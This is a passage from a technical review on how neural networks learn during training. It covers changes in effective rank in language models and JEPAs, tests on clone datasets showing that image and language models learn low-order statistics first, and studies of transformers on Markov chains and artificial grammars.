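The published curve shows no separate steps, but it averages three runs, which would smooth out any steps that came at slightly different times in each run. The curve also describes the predictor, while Simon and colleagues' plots describe embeddings. The two are related, since Tian and colleagues found that the predictor's eigenvectors gradually line up with those of the embeddings. BYOL therefore seems to use more directions as it trains, but there is little evidence that it gains them one at a time.

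### Language models: down, up and down again

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed the Pythia and OLMo-2 models through training. At each checkpoint, they fed the model up to 15,000 text sequences and recorded the final layer's vector at the last token of each sequence, the vector the model uses to predict the next token. They calculated two measures from the covariance matrix of these vectors.

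The first measure was the effective rank, calculated from the eigenvalues. The second was the exponent α of a power law in which the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α. A larger α means the variance is more concentrated in a few directions. With 1,000 directions, an α of 0.5 gives an effective rank of about 790, an α of 1 gives about 180, and an α of 1.5 gives about 19.

Li and colleagues found three phases:

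- **Warm-up.** The effective rank falls quickly while the learning rate is still increasing. The model's output at this stage is repetitive and has little to do with the context.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold. Towards the end of this phase, the model's predictions match the frequencies of word sequences in its training data most closely.
- **Compression.** The effective rank falls again as variance concentrates in the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes in this phase.

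The pattern appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers, and with different texts as input. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so the pattern isn't always limited to three phases. Throughout training, the loss fell almost steadily and did not reflect the changes in rank.

Within each of six models, checkpoints with lower effective rank tended to score higher on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. These correlations don't show that compression improves the model, because accuracy rises over training and any quantity that mostly falls over the same period will correlate negatively with it.

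A transformer trained on time series also lost rank early in training, according to *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026). In a model with random initial weights, the hidden states started out spread almost evenly over all directions, and then their effective rank collapsed in nearly all layers. In a model that had already learned language, the early and late layers lost rank while the middle layers gained some.

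### Can falling rank fit with stepwise learning?

The early fall is compatible with the solvable models, in which stepwise learning makes the effective rank drop and then rise. Effective rank doesn't depend on scale, so it can be high while the embeddings are still tiny. In the linear Barlow Twins model with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1, it starts at about 2.3. By time 2.5 the model has learned one direction, the embeddings are much larger along it than along the others, and the effective rank has fallen to 1.06. It then climbs to 2 by time 10 and to 3 by time 30.

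The later compression is harder to explain. In the Barlow Twins model, every learned direction ends with the same strength, so the effective rank can't fall late in training. A language model's loss doesn't set equal strength as a target, so the strengths can differ, and effective rank can fall even when the model keeps every direction. For example, if a model's embeddings have a variance of 4 along each of two directions, and later have variances of 16, 4 and 1 along three, the model has gained a direction and weakened none, but its effective rank has dropped from 2 to 1.95.

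Li and colleagues reproduced all the phases in a small model with linear features, trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The features for common classes separated first and then spread out, which raised the effective rank. Rare classes separated later. The model had too few dimensions to give each class its own, so it reused existing directions, and the strongest of these grew faster than the rest.

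The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the features had about as many dimensions as there were classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. With squared error, the effective rank rose and soon levelled off. This may explain why the solvable models, which mostly use squared errors, predict that the rank grows without later falling.

For the small model, Li and colleagues proved that each singular value of the features grows at a rate proportional to its own size. This alone doesn't explain compression, because if the constant of proportionality were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and the effective rank wouldn't change. Compression requires stronger directions to grow by a larger factor, as they did in the simulation. The proof also assumes that learning from one example doesn't change the features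 of another, which is untrue of real language models.

These results show that rank doesn't always grow during training, at least in language models, but not whether these models learn directions one by one. Effective rank and α each summarize the whole spectrum in one number, so the same rise could come from ten directions arriving together or in sequence. Distinguishing these cases would require plotting the individual eigenvalues at closely spaced checkpoints.

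Later stages of training can raise or lower the rank. Li and colleagues also studied Tülu 3.1, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained further to follow instructions. The effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues link this to a narrower range of answers, although the evidence is a correlation.

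### JEPAs and masked-image models

The theory of drive and decay predicts that some directions in a JEPA will die out, and measurements show this can happen even from an ordinary start. De Melo Costa and colleagues trained T-JEPA, a transformer version for tables, on two datasets. In the settings where they expected learning to be easier, the average effective rank fell from 7.1 to 4.2, while the loss rounded to 0.000. With the modified predictor they also used in I-JEPA, the rank rose from 6.8 to 12.5 and accuracy was 43.3% instead of 28.2%, although the loss was much higher, at 0.457.

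In LeJEPA, a penalty called SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) used the participation ratio to measure how close training gets to this target. This ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For eigenvalues 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or 1.22, which is lower than the effective rank of 1.38.

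In networks with 64-dimensional embeddings trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the participation ratio rose from 22.6 at epoch 40 to 40.0 at epoch 200 with SIGReg. With a different penalty, it was already between 49 and 53 from epoch 40 onwards. So the speed at which directions fill up depends heavily on the penalty, and a low rank halfway through training may not mean that the data are hard to learn.

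The number of inputs affects these measurements too. Das and Chaudhari point out that 256 random samples from a 64-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction have a participation ratio of only about 51. With 10,000 samples, it would be about 63.6. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to use the same number of inputs, and preferably many more inputs than dimensions.

Simon and colleagues had suggested masked-image models as an untested case. The loss for these models doesn't directly reward embeddings that span many directions. *Far from the Crowd* (2026) measured effective rank during training on satellite images. The effective rank of a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs missing patches, swung widely from one epoch to the next. With MoCo v2, a contrastive method, it grew slowly on the same kind of data.

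Changing the order of the training images raised the effective rank for both methods and smoothed out the masked autoencoder's swings. The shape of a rank curve therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the task. With one measurement per epoch, the swings could also hide any short steps, so these curves are weak evidence on whether masked-image models learn one direction at a time.

### What a count of directions leaves out

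A spectrum shows how many directions the embeddings occupy and how evenly they are spread across them. It is good for detecting collapse, which may not show up at all in a JEPA's loss, but less useful for judging quality. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes a high effective rank as necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of De Melo Costa and colleagues, adding SIGReg to I-JEPA gave an effective rank of 186 and an accuracy of 29.2%. Their modified predictor gave almost the same rank, but its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher.

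A task may depend on directions with relatively little variance. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from trained language models. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of the SciQ questions correctly. Without its ten strongest directions it answered 84.9% correctly, but with only those ten it answered 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. The information the model needed for these questions was spread over many weaker directions, which have little effect on the effective rank.

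The number of useful directions also depends on the amount of labelled data. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) reports that when researchers train a simple classifier on Pythia's embeddings with a small labelled dataset, keeping fewer of the top directions helps more for models that have trained longer. With only about 100 labelled examples, however, keeping many directions is better again, because the strongest ones are poorly aligned with the task.

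Researchers also can't tell from eigenvalues what a direction represents. They can look at the inputs at either end of it, but a direction may mix several properties, and one property may be spread over several directions. Dictionary methods address this problem more directly by trying to split embeddings into individual features.

The curves alone don't show what causes a step. When an eigenvalue rises as the loss drops, the new direction may account for the drop, or a change elsewhere in the network may have caused both. The training schedule can also be responsible. In the language models, for example, the early fall in rank coincided with the increase in the learning rate. Researchers could test whether the schedule caused the fall by repeating the run with a different schedule and checking whether the timing of the fall changes.

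## Tests of image models on altered images

Researchers alter images to find out which statistics of the data a network uses, because the eigenvalues of its embeddings don't show this. They build clone datasets, which have the same low-order statistics as the real images, such as the means and covariances of the pixels, but no further structure. If a network does equally well on real images and on a clone, the extra structure in the real images isn't helping it yet. Once it does better on the real images, it must be using something that the clone lacks.

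Suppose, for example, that a pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a denoiser has to recover its value after we add Gaussian noise of variance 1. In the clone, the pixel values come from a standard Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance. The best linear denoiser halves its input, and its average squared error is 0.5 on both datasets. The best possible denoiser for the real pixel applies tanh, which pushes most outputs towards +1 or −1. Its error is 0.45 on the real data and 0.56 on the clone. A linear denoiser can't produce such a gap, because its squared error depends only on means and covariances.

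### Training on clones and testing on real images

Refinetti and colleagues built clones of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. They trained one ResNet-18 on each clone and another on the real images, all from the same initial weights. They then tested every network on real images and recorded how long each clone-trained network was as accurate as the one trained on real images.

| Clone | Source of the images | Accuracy matches for |
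|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class, with that class's mean and covariance | about 50 steps |
| WGAN | One generative network per class | about 1,000 steps |
| cifar5m | A large diffusion model, with labels from another network | about 2,000 steps |

Each step used 128 images, so 50 steps cover 6,400 images and 2,000 steps make about five passes through the training set. For the first 50 steps, the network learned nothing useful from the real images that it couldn't have learned from means and covariances.

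No clone can be exact up to the third order and have no structure beyond it, because if all of a distribution's cumulants vanish beyond some order, that order can be at most two. Refinetti and colleagues therefore turned to generative networks. Standard generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced convincing images, but with the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means. A variant called the Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, came much closer to the right values.

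The lower two rows of the table thus rank clones by realism, not by the order of their statistics, and the experiment doesn't show that networks finish learning third-order statistics before starting on fourth-order ones. The results even suggest that they don't. WGAN and cifar5m images probably differ in their third- and fourth-order cumulants, yet the networks trained on them kept performing similarly long after both had diverged from the one trained on Gaussians. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only a part of each cumulant matters at that stage.

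A two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, learned in a similar order. A ResNet-18 that had already trained on ImageNet also went through the same stages, only faster, which suggests that the bias toward simple statistics does not come solely from random initial weights. Random weights were a possible cause because sums of many randomly weighted pixels tend to look Gaussian, which could hide higher-order structure from a new network.

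However, the early stage can be very short. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two smallest networks at first matched their counterparts trained on Gaussian data, but the deeper networks diverged from theirs almost immediately.

Two networks can also reach the same accuracy through different computations. If each classifies 40% of images correctly and their successes are unrelated, both will be right on only 16% of the images. Refinetti and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy, and they call for finer comparisons of the networks' behaviour and internal layers.

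### Training on real images and testing on altered ones

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training classifiers on real images and testing them on altered ones throughout training. This examines the network of interest directly instead of comparing it with a second one. They had two criteria for whether a network uses only low-order statistics, and they ran a test for each. In the grafting test, they gave images from class A the low-order statistics of class B and checked whether the network classified them as B. In the deletion test, they removed the higher-order statistics and checked whether the network stayed accurate.

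Grafting uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the samples as little as possible. For a single Gaussian variable, this means shifting the mean and rescaling the spread. Suppose a pixel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in photographs of airplanes, and a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 40 in photographs of frogs. An airplane pixel with a value of 110 is half a standard deviation above its mean, so it becomes 160. The full method transforms all the pixels together, so that the edited airplane photographs have the same means and covariances as the frog photographs.

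A simpler edit adjusts each pixel separately and mainly affects first-order statistics. For example, a value at the 70th percentile for class A becomes the value at the 70th percentile for class B. When Belrose and colleagues edited a photograph of a Pekinese dog towards the goldfish class, the grass became slightly darker and the fur turned reddish, but the picture still clearly showed a dog.

To delete all but the required statistics, the researchers generated new images from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution with those statistics. With fixed means and covariances and no limits on pixel values, this is a Gaussian. Real pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the researchers also produced samples within these limits. For the first-order version, they drew each pixel independently from its own distribution within the class.

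The tests went no further than third-order statistics, which already required a lot of computation. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and a table of the averages for every triple of values would take nearly eight terabytes. Even with a method that avoided storing the whole table, generating the third-order images took 36 hours, compared with about a minute for second-order ones.

The main tests used two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2, each in five sizes and trained for 65,536 steps of 128 images. Accuracy was the share of edited images classified as the target class, whose statistics had been grafted onto them. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would score 10%, and a network unaffected by the grafted statistics would score well below that because it would still predict the original class. Accuracy on first-order edits peaked near step 512.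 On second-order edits, ConvNeXt V2 reached more than 40% near step 1,024.

Accuracy then fell, often to below 10% by the end. We would expect this if the networks had come to rely on higher-order statistics. The edited airplane still has the outline of an airplane, so a network that uses outlines will classify it as an airplane.

The deletion tests gave similar results. Accuracy on first-order samples peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on second-order samples. On some datasets, networks early in training classified the independent-pixel images better than real ones. They later lost much of this ability too.

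This second decline is harder to interpret. The maximum-entropy versions of CIFAR-10 photographs look nothing like airplanes or frogs. A network that fails on them may have stopped using means and covariances, or it may still use them but give other features more weight. It may also respond erratically because nothing in its training resembled these images. High accuracy on a clone is therefore better evidence than low accuracy, because a network can classify the clone well only if it can use the statistics that the clone preserves.

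The size of the effect depends on the dataset. Accuracy declined little on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, probably because means and covariances alone produce realistic images for these datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, no network ever beat random guessing on first-order samples. House numbers come in so many colours and fonts that the average pixel values contain little information about the digit.

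Belrose and colleagues also assembled CIFARNet, a dataset of 200,000 larger photographs in classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. Peak accuracy on second-order samples was somewhat lower for CIFARNet, and they suggest that networks may start using higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels.

The size of the network made little difference. The timing of the peaks is less general, because both occurred in the first 2,000 steps, while the learning rate was still increasing. As a check, Belrose and colleagues also trained a third architecture, RegNet-Y, with a different optimiser and no initial increase in the learning rate. Its accuracy on the edited images also rose well above chance.

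### Denoisers, which learn without labels

Refinetti's and Belrose's groups trained all their classifiers with labels. Labels change what the test measures, because the statistics useful to a classifier are those that differ between classes, such as the average colours of frogs and ships. A self-supervised network has no classes to separate, so the clone used to test it copies the statistics of the whole dataset.

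Bardone and colleagues ran this version of the test on a diffusion model. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then expands it again, to predict the noise they had added to greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. During training they measured the network's loss on noisy versions of three datasets: real test images, Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance, and Gaussian images with the same mean but unrelated pixels.

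At first, the loss was the same on the real images, the mean-only clone and the full Gaussian clone. The loss on the mean-only clone then stopped improving, while the other two kept falling together. After about 1,000 steps, the loss on the real images fell below the loss on the full Gaussian clone. Bardone and colleagues conclude that the U-Net had begun to use correlations beyond pairs of pixels. The result held when they tested a single level of noise at a time. It also held for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, although the loss curves were noisier.

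This result is direct evidence for the distributional simplicity bias in self-supervised image training. The order, though not the timing, agrees with the theory of a single-neuron denoiser. An approximately linear denoiser would produce the early match, as in the one-pixel example, but equal average losses don't prove that the U-Net was linear, because a nonlinear one could do slightly better on some images and slightly worse on others. The experiment covers only denoising, so joint-embedding networks such as Barlow Twins might behave differently.

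### The order of directions in diffusion models

The Gaussian clone treats the covariance matrix as a single unit. But the variance along each of its eigenvectors is a separate second-order statistic, and a diffusion model might learn these one after another. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, worked out the order for a linear denoiser. If the data have variance λ along an eigenvector, the error in the denoiser's weights along it shrinks as

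e^(−2ηt(σ² + λ))

where η is the learning rate, t the training time and σ² the variance of the noise. Directions with a large variance converge first, while those with a variance far below σ² all converge at about the same slow rate.

Generating an image combines denoisers for many noise levels. Wang and Pehlevan calculated the variance of the generated images and found that the time to learn a direction is roughly inversely proportional to the variance of the training data along it, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In photographs of faces, the directions with the most variance describe broad shapes and those with the least describe fine texture. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that stopping training too early could explain some of the errors in detail in generated images, such as badly drawn finger joints.

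The rule predicts that learning time is inversely proportional to variance. Researchers tested it by generating images throughout training and measuring their variance along the eigenvectors of the training data. In a deep, fully connected network trained on small photographs of faces, directions with more variance were still learned first, but variance affected learning time less than predicted. Learning time was proportional to λ^(−0.48) for directions whose variance had to grow and λ^(−0.35) for those whose variance had to shrink, where λ is the training data's variance along the direction. A tenfold drop in λ made learning take about 3 times as long in the first case and 2.2 times as long in the second, instead of 10 times.

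Variance shrank in 2,914 directions and grew in 57. At the start of training, the generated images are mostly noise, which has too much variance in the weak directions. Learning fine detail therefore involves removing variance as well as adding it. Wang and Pehlevan left out directions that started within a factor of two of their target, because their learning times were unreliable.

The order essentially disappeared in a convolutional U-Net, the standard network for generating images. The growing directions rose together, and the shrinking ones fell together later. Early samples contained locally coherent patches instead of blurred faces. A convolution applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so changing one filter affects many directions at once. Convolutional networks with only 4 channels learned more slowly and in a clearer order than those with 128 channels, which learned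 the directions almost simultaneously.

Wang and Pehlevan's result, together with those of Bardone and colleagues, suggests that a U-Net can learn covariances before higher-order statistics without learning the directions of the covariance matrix one at a time. The comparison isn't exact because the two groups used different U-Nets. Wang and Pehlevan measured directions in generated images, not in embeddings, so their result doesn't contradict the steps that Simon and colleagues found in ResNets. It shows that the architecture can remove an order that the data alone would produce.

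Very late in training, diffusion models can start to memorise individual training images. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, explain this delay using the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix. Training shows the network each image many times with different noise, so the matrix contains clusters of related inputs. These clusters create a separate group of small eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors follow the noise added to particular images. The large eigenvalues belong to features shared across the dataset, and a very wide network learns those first.

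In the simplest setting, with n training images of d pixels each and n much larger than d, memorisation takes roughly n/d times as long as learning the shared features, so doubling the number of images doubles the delay. Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups of eigenvalues in U-Nets of ordinary width, and penalising the small ones suppressed memorisation. An improvement late in training may therefore come from copying individual images instead of learning higher-order statistics. Testing on images the network has never seen helps to distinguish the two.

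### Simple statistics and what people find simple

A feature that people find simple can depend on high-order pixel statistics. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, illustrate this with photographs of a bird and a snake. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariances, while higher-order correlations depend on the phases. An image with the snake's amplitudes and the bird's phases looks like a noisy bird. People therefore rely mainly on the higher-order information, which networks tend to learn later.

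Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer classifier on labelled close-ups of cotton and lace, then tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training, it did about as well on the swapped images as on the originals, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the swapped images, which means it had started to use phases.

They also changed the training images. Learning began much later when they set all the amplitudes to one, so that only the phases could distinguish the classes. It began sooner when they instead gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, even though these still contained no information about the class. The same happened with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes. Ricci and colleagues explain that natural amplitudes make some directions in the data much stronger than others, which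 helps a network find phase information in those directions. Low-order statistics that are useless for the task can therefore still speed up the learning of higher-order ones.

The order of a statistic also depends on how the data are encoded. The average product of two pixels is a second-order statistic, but it would be first-order if the dataset stored that product as an extra number, even though the images would be the same. Refinetti and colleagues suggest building clones from patches or other features instead of single pixels, which could produce a different ranking.

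We can know that a network uses higher-order statistics without knowing what it has learned to recognise. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* raises the possibility that higher-order correlations are too complex to translate into categories people would recognise. A network that does better on real images than on altered ones might be using the outline of an ear, or a pattern across many pixels that has no name.

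## Tests of language models on altered and artificial text

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, using text that keeps only some statistics of real writing, such as n-gram counts. Others have trained small transformers on artificial languages. Because these researchers know the languages' rules, they can calculate the best prediction from any amount of context and compare it with the model's.

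### Random text with realistic word counts

Belrose and colleagues counted single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and generated random text from the counts. They drew each token of the unigram text independently according to its overall frequency, and each token of the bigram text according to how often it follows the previous token. They also made 3-gram and 4-gram versions from part of the Pile, then measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on all four kinds of text.

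A model that used exactly the right frequencies would have the lowest possible average loss, which is 2.89 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character) on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text.

Pythia's loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, then fell again. The low point came earlier on the unigram text than on the bigram text, as the distributional simplicity bias predicts.

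The first fall and the rise resemble the results for image classifiers. Early in training, the models rely on simple frequencies, which are all the random text contains. They then learn longer patterns that don't hold in the random text. For example, after "once upon a", a model that has learned the phrase gives "time" a high probability, but in bigram text the next word depends only on "a" and could be almost any noun.

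The image classifiers showed no second fall. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the second fall in the language models comes from in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a sequence to improve its predictions for the rest. If so, the loss should be lower at later positions in a sequence. They checked this at six checkpoints of the largest model, Pythia-12B. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000, it was somewhat lower at later positions on the unigram text, and after step 8,000 it was lower at later positions on both kinds of text.

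This evidence is correlational, and the timing fits the unigram text better. On the bigram text, the overall loss started falling around step 1,000, well before loss began to decline with position in the sequence. It's also unclear what the model learns from the context. All the unigram sequences have the same frequencies, so the model may recognise scrambled text and use the frequencies it learned early in training.

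In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models overwrite their early n-gram features, while large ones have enough capacity to keep them. The loss on 3-gram text never rose, but it levelled off at about the time the unigram and bigram losses rose.

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on chance or on the learning-rate schedule. Four of the smaller models gave nearly the same curves when trained again with different random seeds. Belrose and colleagues also retrained the two smallest models with the learning rate rising over 14,300 steps, far beyond the point where the loss turns, and this did not consistently change the shape of the curves.

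### Clones that limit how many tokens interact

Bigram text keeps only the relationships between pairs of adjacent tokens. The Pythia tests therefore can't separate the effects of the number of tokens in a pattern and the distance between them. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, limited the number of tokens but not the distance.

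Suppose a model has to fill in the blank in "the film was not bad, so I ___ it". "Not" and "bad" each suggest a negative word on their own, but together they suggest "liked". Their combined effect is a third-order interaction because it involves two visible tokens and the hidden one.

Rende and colleagues controlled the order of the interactions by changing how attention works. An attention layer gives each position a weighted sum of information from other positions. The weights depend on the tokens in an ordinary transformer, but only on the positions in factored attention. With one layer of factored attention, the score for each candidate word is a sum of separate contributions, each involving one visible token and the hidden one, so the model captures only second-order interactions.

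To reach higher orders, Rende and colleagues stacked several layers and squared the values between them. Squaring a sum produces products, as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², so two layers can combine two visible tokens with the hidden one. Each further squaring doubles the number of visible tokens that can appear in a product. A model with n layers has n − 1 squarings and therefore captures interactions up to order

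2^(n − 1) + 1

This gives order 3 for two layers, 9 for four layers and 33 for six. Connections that skip the squaring preserve the lower orders.

They trained these models to fill in hidden tokens in two datasets: WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models. They then used each trained model to turn real text into a clone:

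1. Hide one token in a real sequence.
2. Draw a replacement from the model's predictions.
3. Accept or reject it using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which favours sequences that the model scores highly.
4. Repeat for other positions, making many passes through the sequence.

The third step is needed because a masked model's predictions at different positions may not match any single distribution over whole sequences. For TinyStories, Rende and colleagues rewrote 620 sequences in this way, with 20 passes through each. In the two-layer clone, a story about a restless cat then contained the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

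They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer, similar to the language model BERT, on the real WikiText-103 and tested it on the clones. Its loss was nearly the same on all of them for about 20 epochs, then began to differ. On the low-order clones, the loss stopped improving after about 60 epochs, but on the high-order clone it kept falling.

The results on TinyStories were similar:

| Highest order in the clone | Loss on the clone |
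|---|---|
| 3 | Little change after 10,000 steps |
| 9 | Improves until about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer GPT-Neo model, which learns by next-token prediction, also stopped improving on low-order clones first, within about 500 steps.

As in the image tests, a flat curve doesn't show that the model has finished learning the low-order interactions, because the high-order interactions it has newly learned may be making its predictions on the clone worse. The limit on the order is also probably inexact, because Rende and colleagues kept training stable by rescaling the values inside their factored models, and the rescaling depends on many tokens at once. The clones may also keep traces of the real sequences they started from, although 70 passes gave about the same loss as 20.

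### Why higher orders wait for the earlier layers

Rende and colleagues also generated artificial data in which tokens interact only in groups of four. A one-layer factored model reached the best loss possible with second-order interactions, and a two-layer model reached the best possible with third-order ones. A three-layer model learned the full pattern after its loss had levelled off at each of these values.

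The layers of that model changed one at a time. The last layer's weights moved first, as the loss approached the second-order plateau, then the middle layer's moved, and finally the first layer's.

A small example shows why. Suppose a two-layer model predicts a hidden number x₀ from one visible number x, and its output is

y = a(x + (bx)²)

Here b is the first layer's weight and a is the last layer's. With the squared error (x₀ − y)²/2 and b close to zero, gradient flow gives

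da/dt = average(x₀x) − a × average(x²)

db/dt = 2ab × (average(x₀x²) − a × average(x³))

The weight a starts changing immediately and settles at the slope of an ordinary linear regression, which depends only on second-order statistics. The equation for b has b as a factor, so b barely changes while it is tiny and never changes if it starts at zero.

The bracket in the second equation contains only third-order statistics. For Gaussian data with mean zero, these are all zero, and a smaller term left out of the equation pushes b back towards zero. For other data, b can grow exponentially and the model can begin to use third-order interactions. The second-order solution is therefore a saddle point like those in deep linear networks, but escaping this one depends on a higher-order statistic. The calculation covers only two layers and doesn't predict how long the plateaus in the experiment last.

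### Markov chains learned from context

In a Markov chain, the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from such chains. Every sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself and could not rely on frequencies memorised from the training data.

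Suppose a sequence so far is ABAABA. It contains four As and two Bs, so a model that uses only unigram counts predicts A. A model that uses bigram counts bases its prediction on the letters that followed the earlier As, which were B twice and A once. If all chains are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to each count, giving B a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

A two-layer transformer first gave all tokens equal probability, then used unigram counts, and after a long plateau switched quickly to bigram counts. Edelman and colleagues confirmed these stages by comparing the model's predicted probabilities with those of each strategy. When they made each token depend on the previous two, a larger model went through four stages, ending with trigram counts.

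The bigram strategy requires two layers, and a transformer with one layer never switched to it. The first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The second layer then finds positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token and counts the tokens there. This combination is an induction head, which researchers have also found in large language models.

Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the transformer to see why the switch takes so long. At the start, the gradient moves the second layer towards the right solution but gives the first layer no useful information about which earlier position to copy. The first layer begins to favour the previous token only after the second layer has partly learned its role. The last layer therefore learns first here too, although the evidence was less clear in the full transformer.

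The plateau also depends on the data. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which unigram counts carry no information. With two tokens, this happens if A is as likely to change to B as B is to change to A, because both are then equally common in the long run. These transformers learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The unigram solution therefore seems to delay the bigram solution rather than being a necessary step towards it.

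If the training data come from a limited number of chains, the model can also memorise them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found four kinds of solution. The model either memorises the training chains or generalises to new ones, and it does so using either unigram or bigram statistics. A model that has progressed from unigrams to bigrams may therefore still fail on a new chain.

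### Why training pauses at shorter contexts

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explained these pauses for chains of any order. They showed that a solution using too little context can have a gradient close to zero even though better predictions are possible.

Suppose the next token depends on the previous two. After AB, the probability that A comes next is 0.9, and after BB it is 0.3. If both contexts are equally common, the best prediction from the final B alone is 0.6, which is 0.3 too low after AB and 0.3 too high after BB. A change to the model that shifts both predictions equally doesn't help, because the two errors cancel.

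To improve, the model has to treat the two cases differently. This requires an attention head in the first layer to copy the earlier token and the second layer to use the copy. If neither part is in place, a small change to only one has no effect, so the gradient for both is zero.

Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient at these shorter-context solutions approaches zero as the sequence length and certain weights go to infinity. They call the solutions near-stationary points because the gradient is small but not zero in practice.

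They also trained a two-layer transformer on 32-token sequences with five possible tokens, where each token depended on the previous two. Its two first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. At the next loss plateau, both attended to the previous token. One head then switched to the token before that, and the loss fell to its final level.

The theorem explains why training slows down but not how long the slowdown lasts, which also depends on the shape of the loss nearby and on noise in the gradients. It does not explain why the model learns the nearest token first, because under some further assumptions, a solution that uses only the token two places back is also near-stationary. In these chains, that token is as important on average as the previous one.

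### Grammars and the distance between tokens

Human languages also have nested structure, with words forming phrases and phrases forming sentences. A probabilistic context-free grammar imitates this structure. It starts from one hidden symbol and repeatedly replaces hidden symbols with groups of symbols until only visible tokens remain.

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) uses a simple version called the random hierarchy model. In one experiment, each symbol becomes a pair of symbols, so three levels produce eight tokens. Each level has its own 32 symbols, and each symbol has eight possible replacement pairs that no other symbol shares. The network has to predict the eighth token from the other seven.

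The seventh token is the most useful for predicting the eighth because they belong to the same pair. The fifth and sixth share only a grandparent with the eighth, and the first four share only the symbol at the top. Correlations with the eighth token weaken with each level up. In a small training set, random fluctuations hide the weak correlations.

If v is the number of symbols, m the number of replacements for each, and s the size of each group, the number of training sequences needed to detect correlations at level ℓ is about

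P = v × m^(2ℓ − 1)/(1 − m/v^(s − 1))

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, this gives:

| Level | Earlier tokens the network can use | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 340 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million |

Learning each level takes m², or 64, times as many sequences as learning the one before. Even so, the network needs far fewer than the 67 million different sequences that the grammar can produce, because pairs that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the last token. The network can therefore group these pairs and treat each group as one symbol, much as word2vec gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts.

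Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on datasets of different sizes, and the final loss fell in steps at roughly the sizes the formula predicts. They also found evidence for the idea in Shakespeare's plays, where the correlation between two text characters falls roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. Random fluctuations in the measured correlation fall as one over the square root of the amount of data, so doubling the distance over which a model can use context should take about seven times (2^2.8) as much text. When they limited the context available to their models, more data stopped reducing the loss at about the predicted point.

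In this grammar, models learn the correlations of nearby pairs first because they are stronger. The distributional simplicity bias doesn't predict this order by distance, since all these correlations are second-order.

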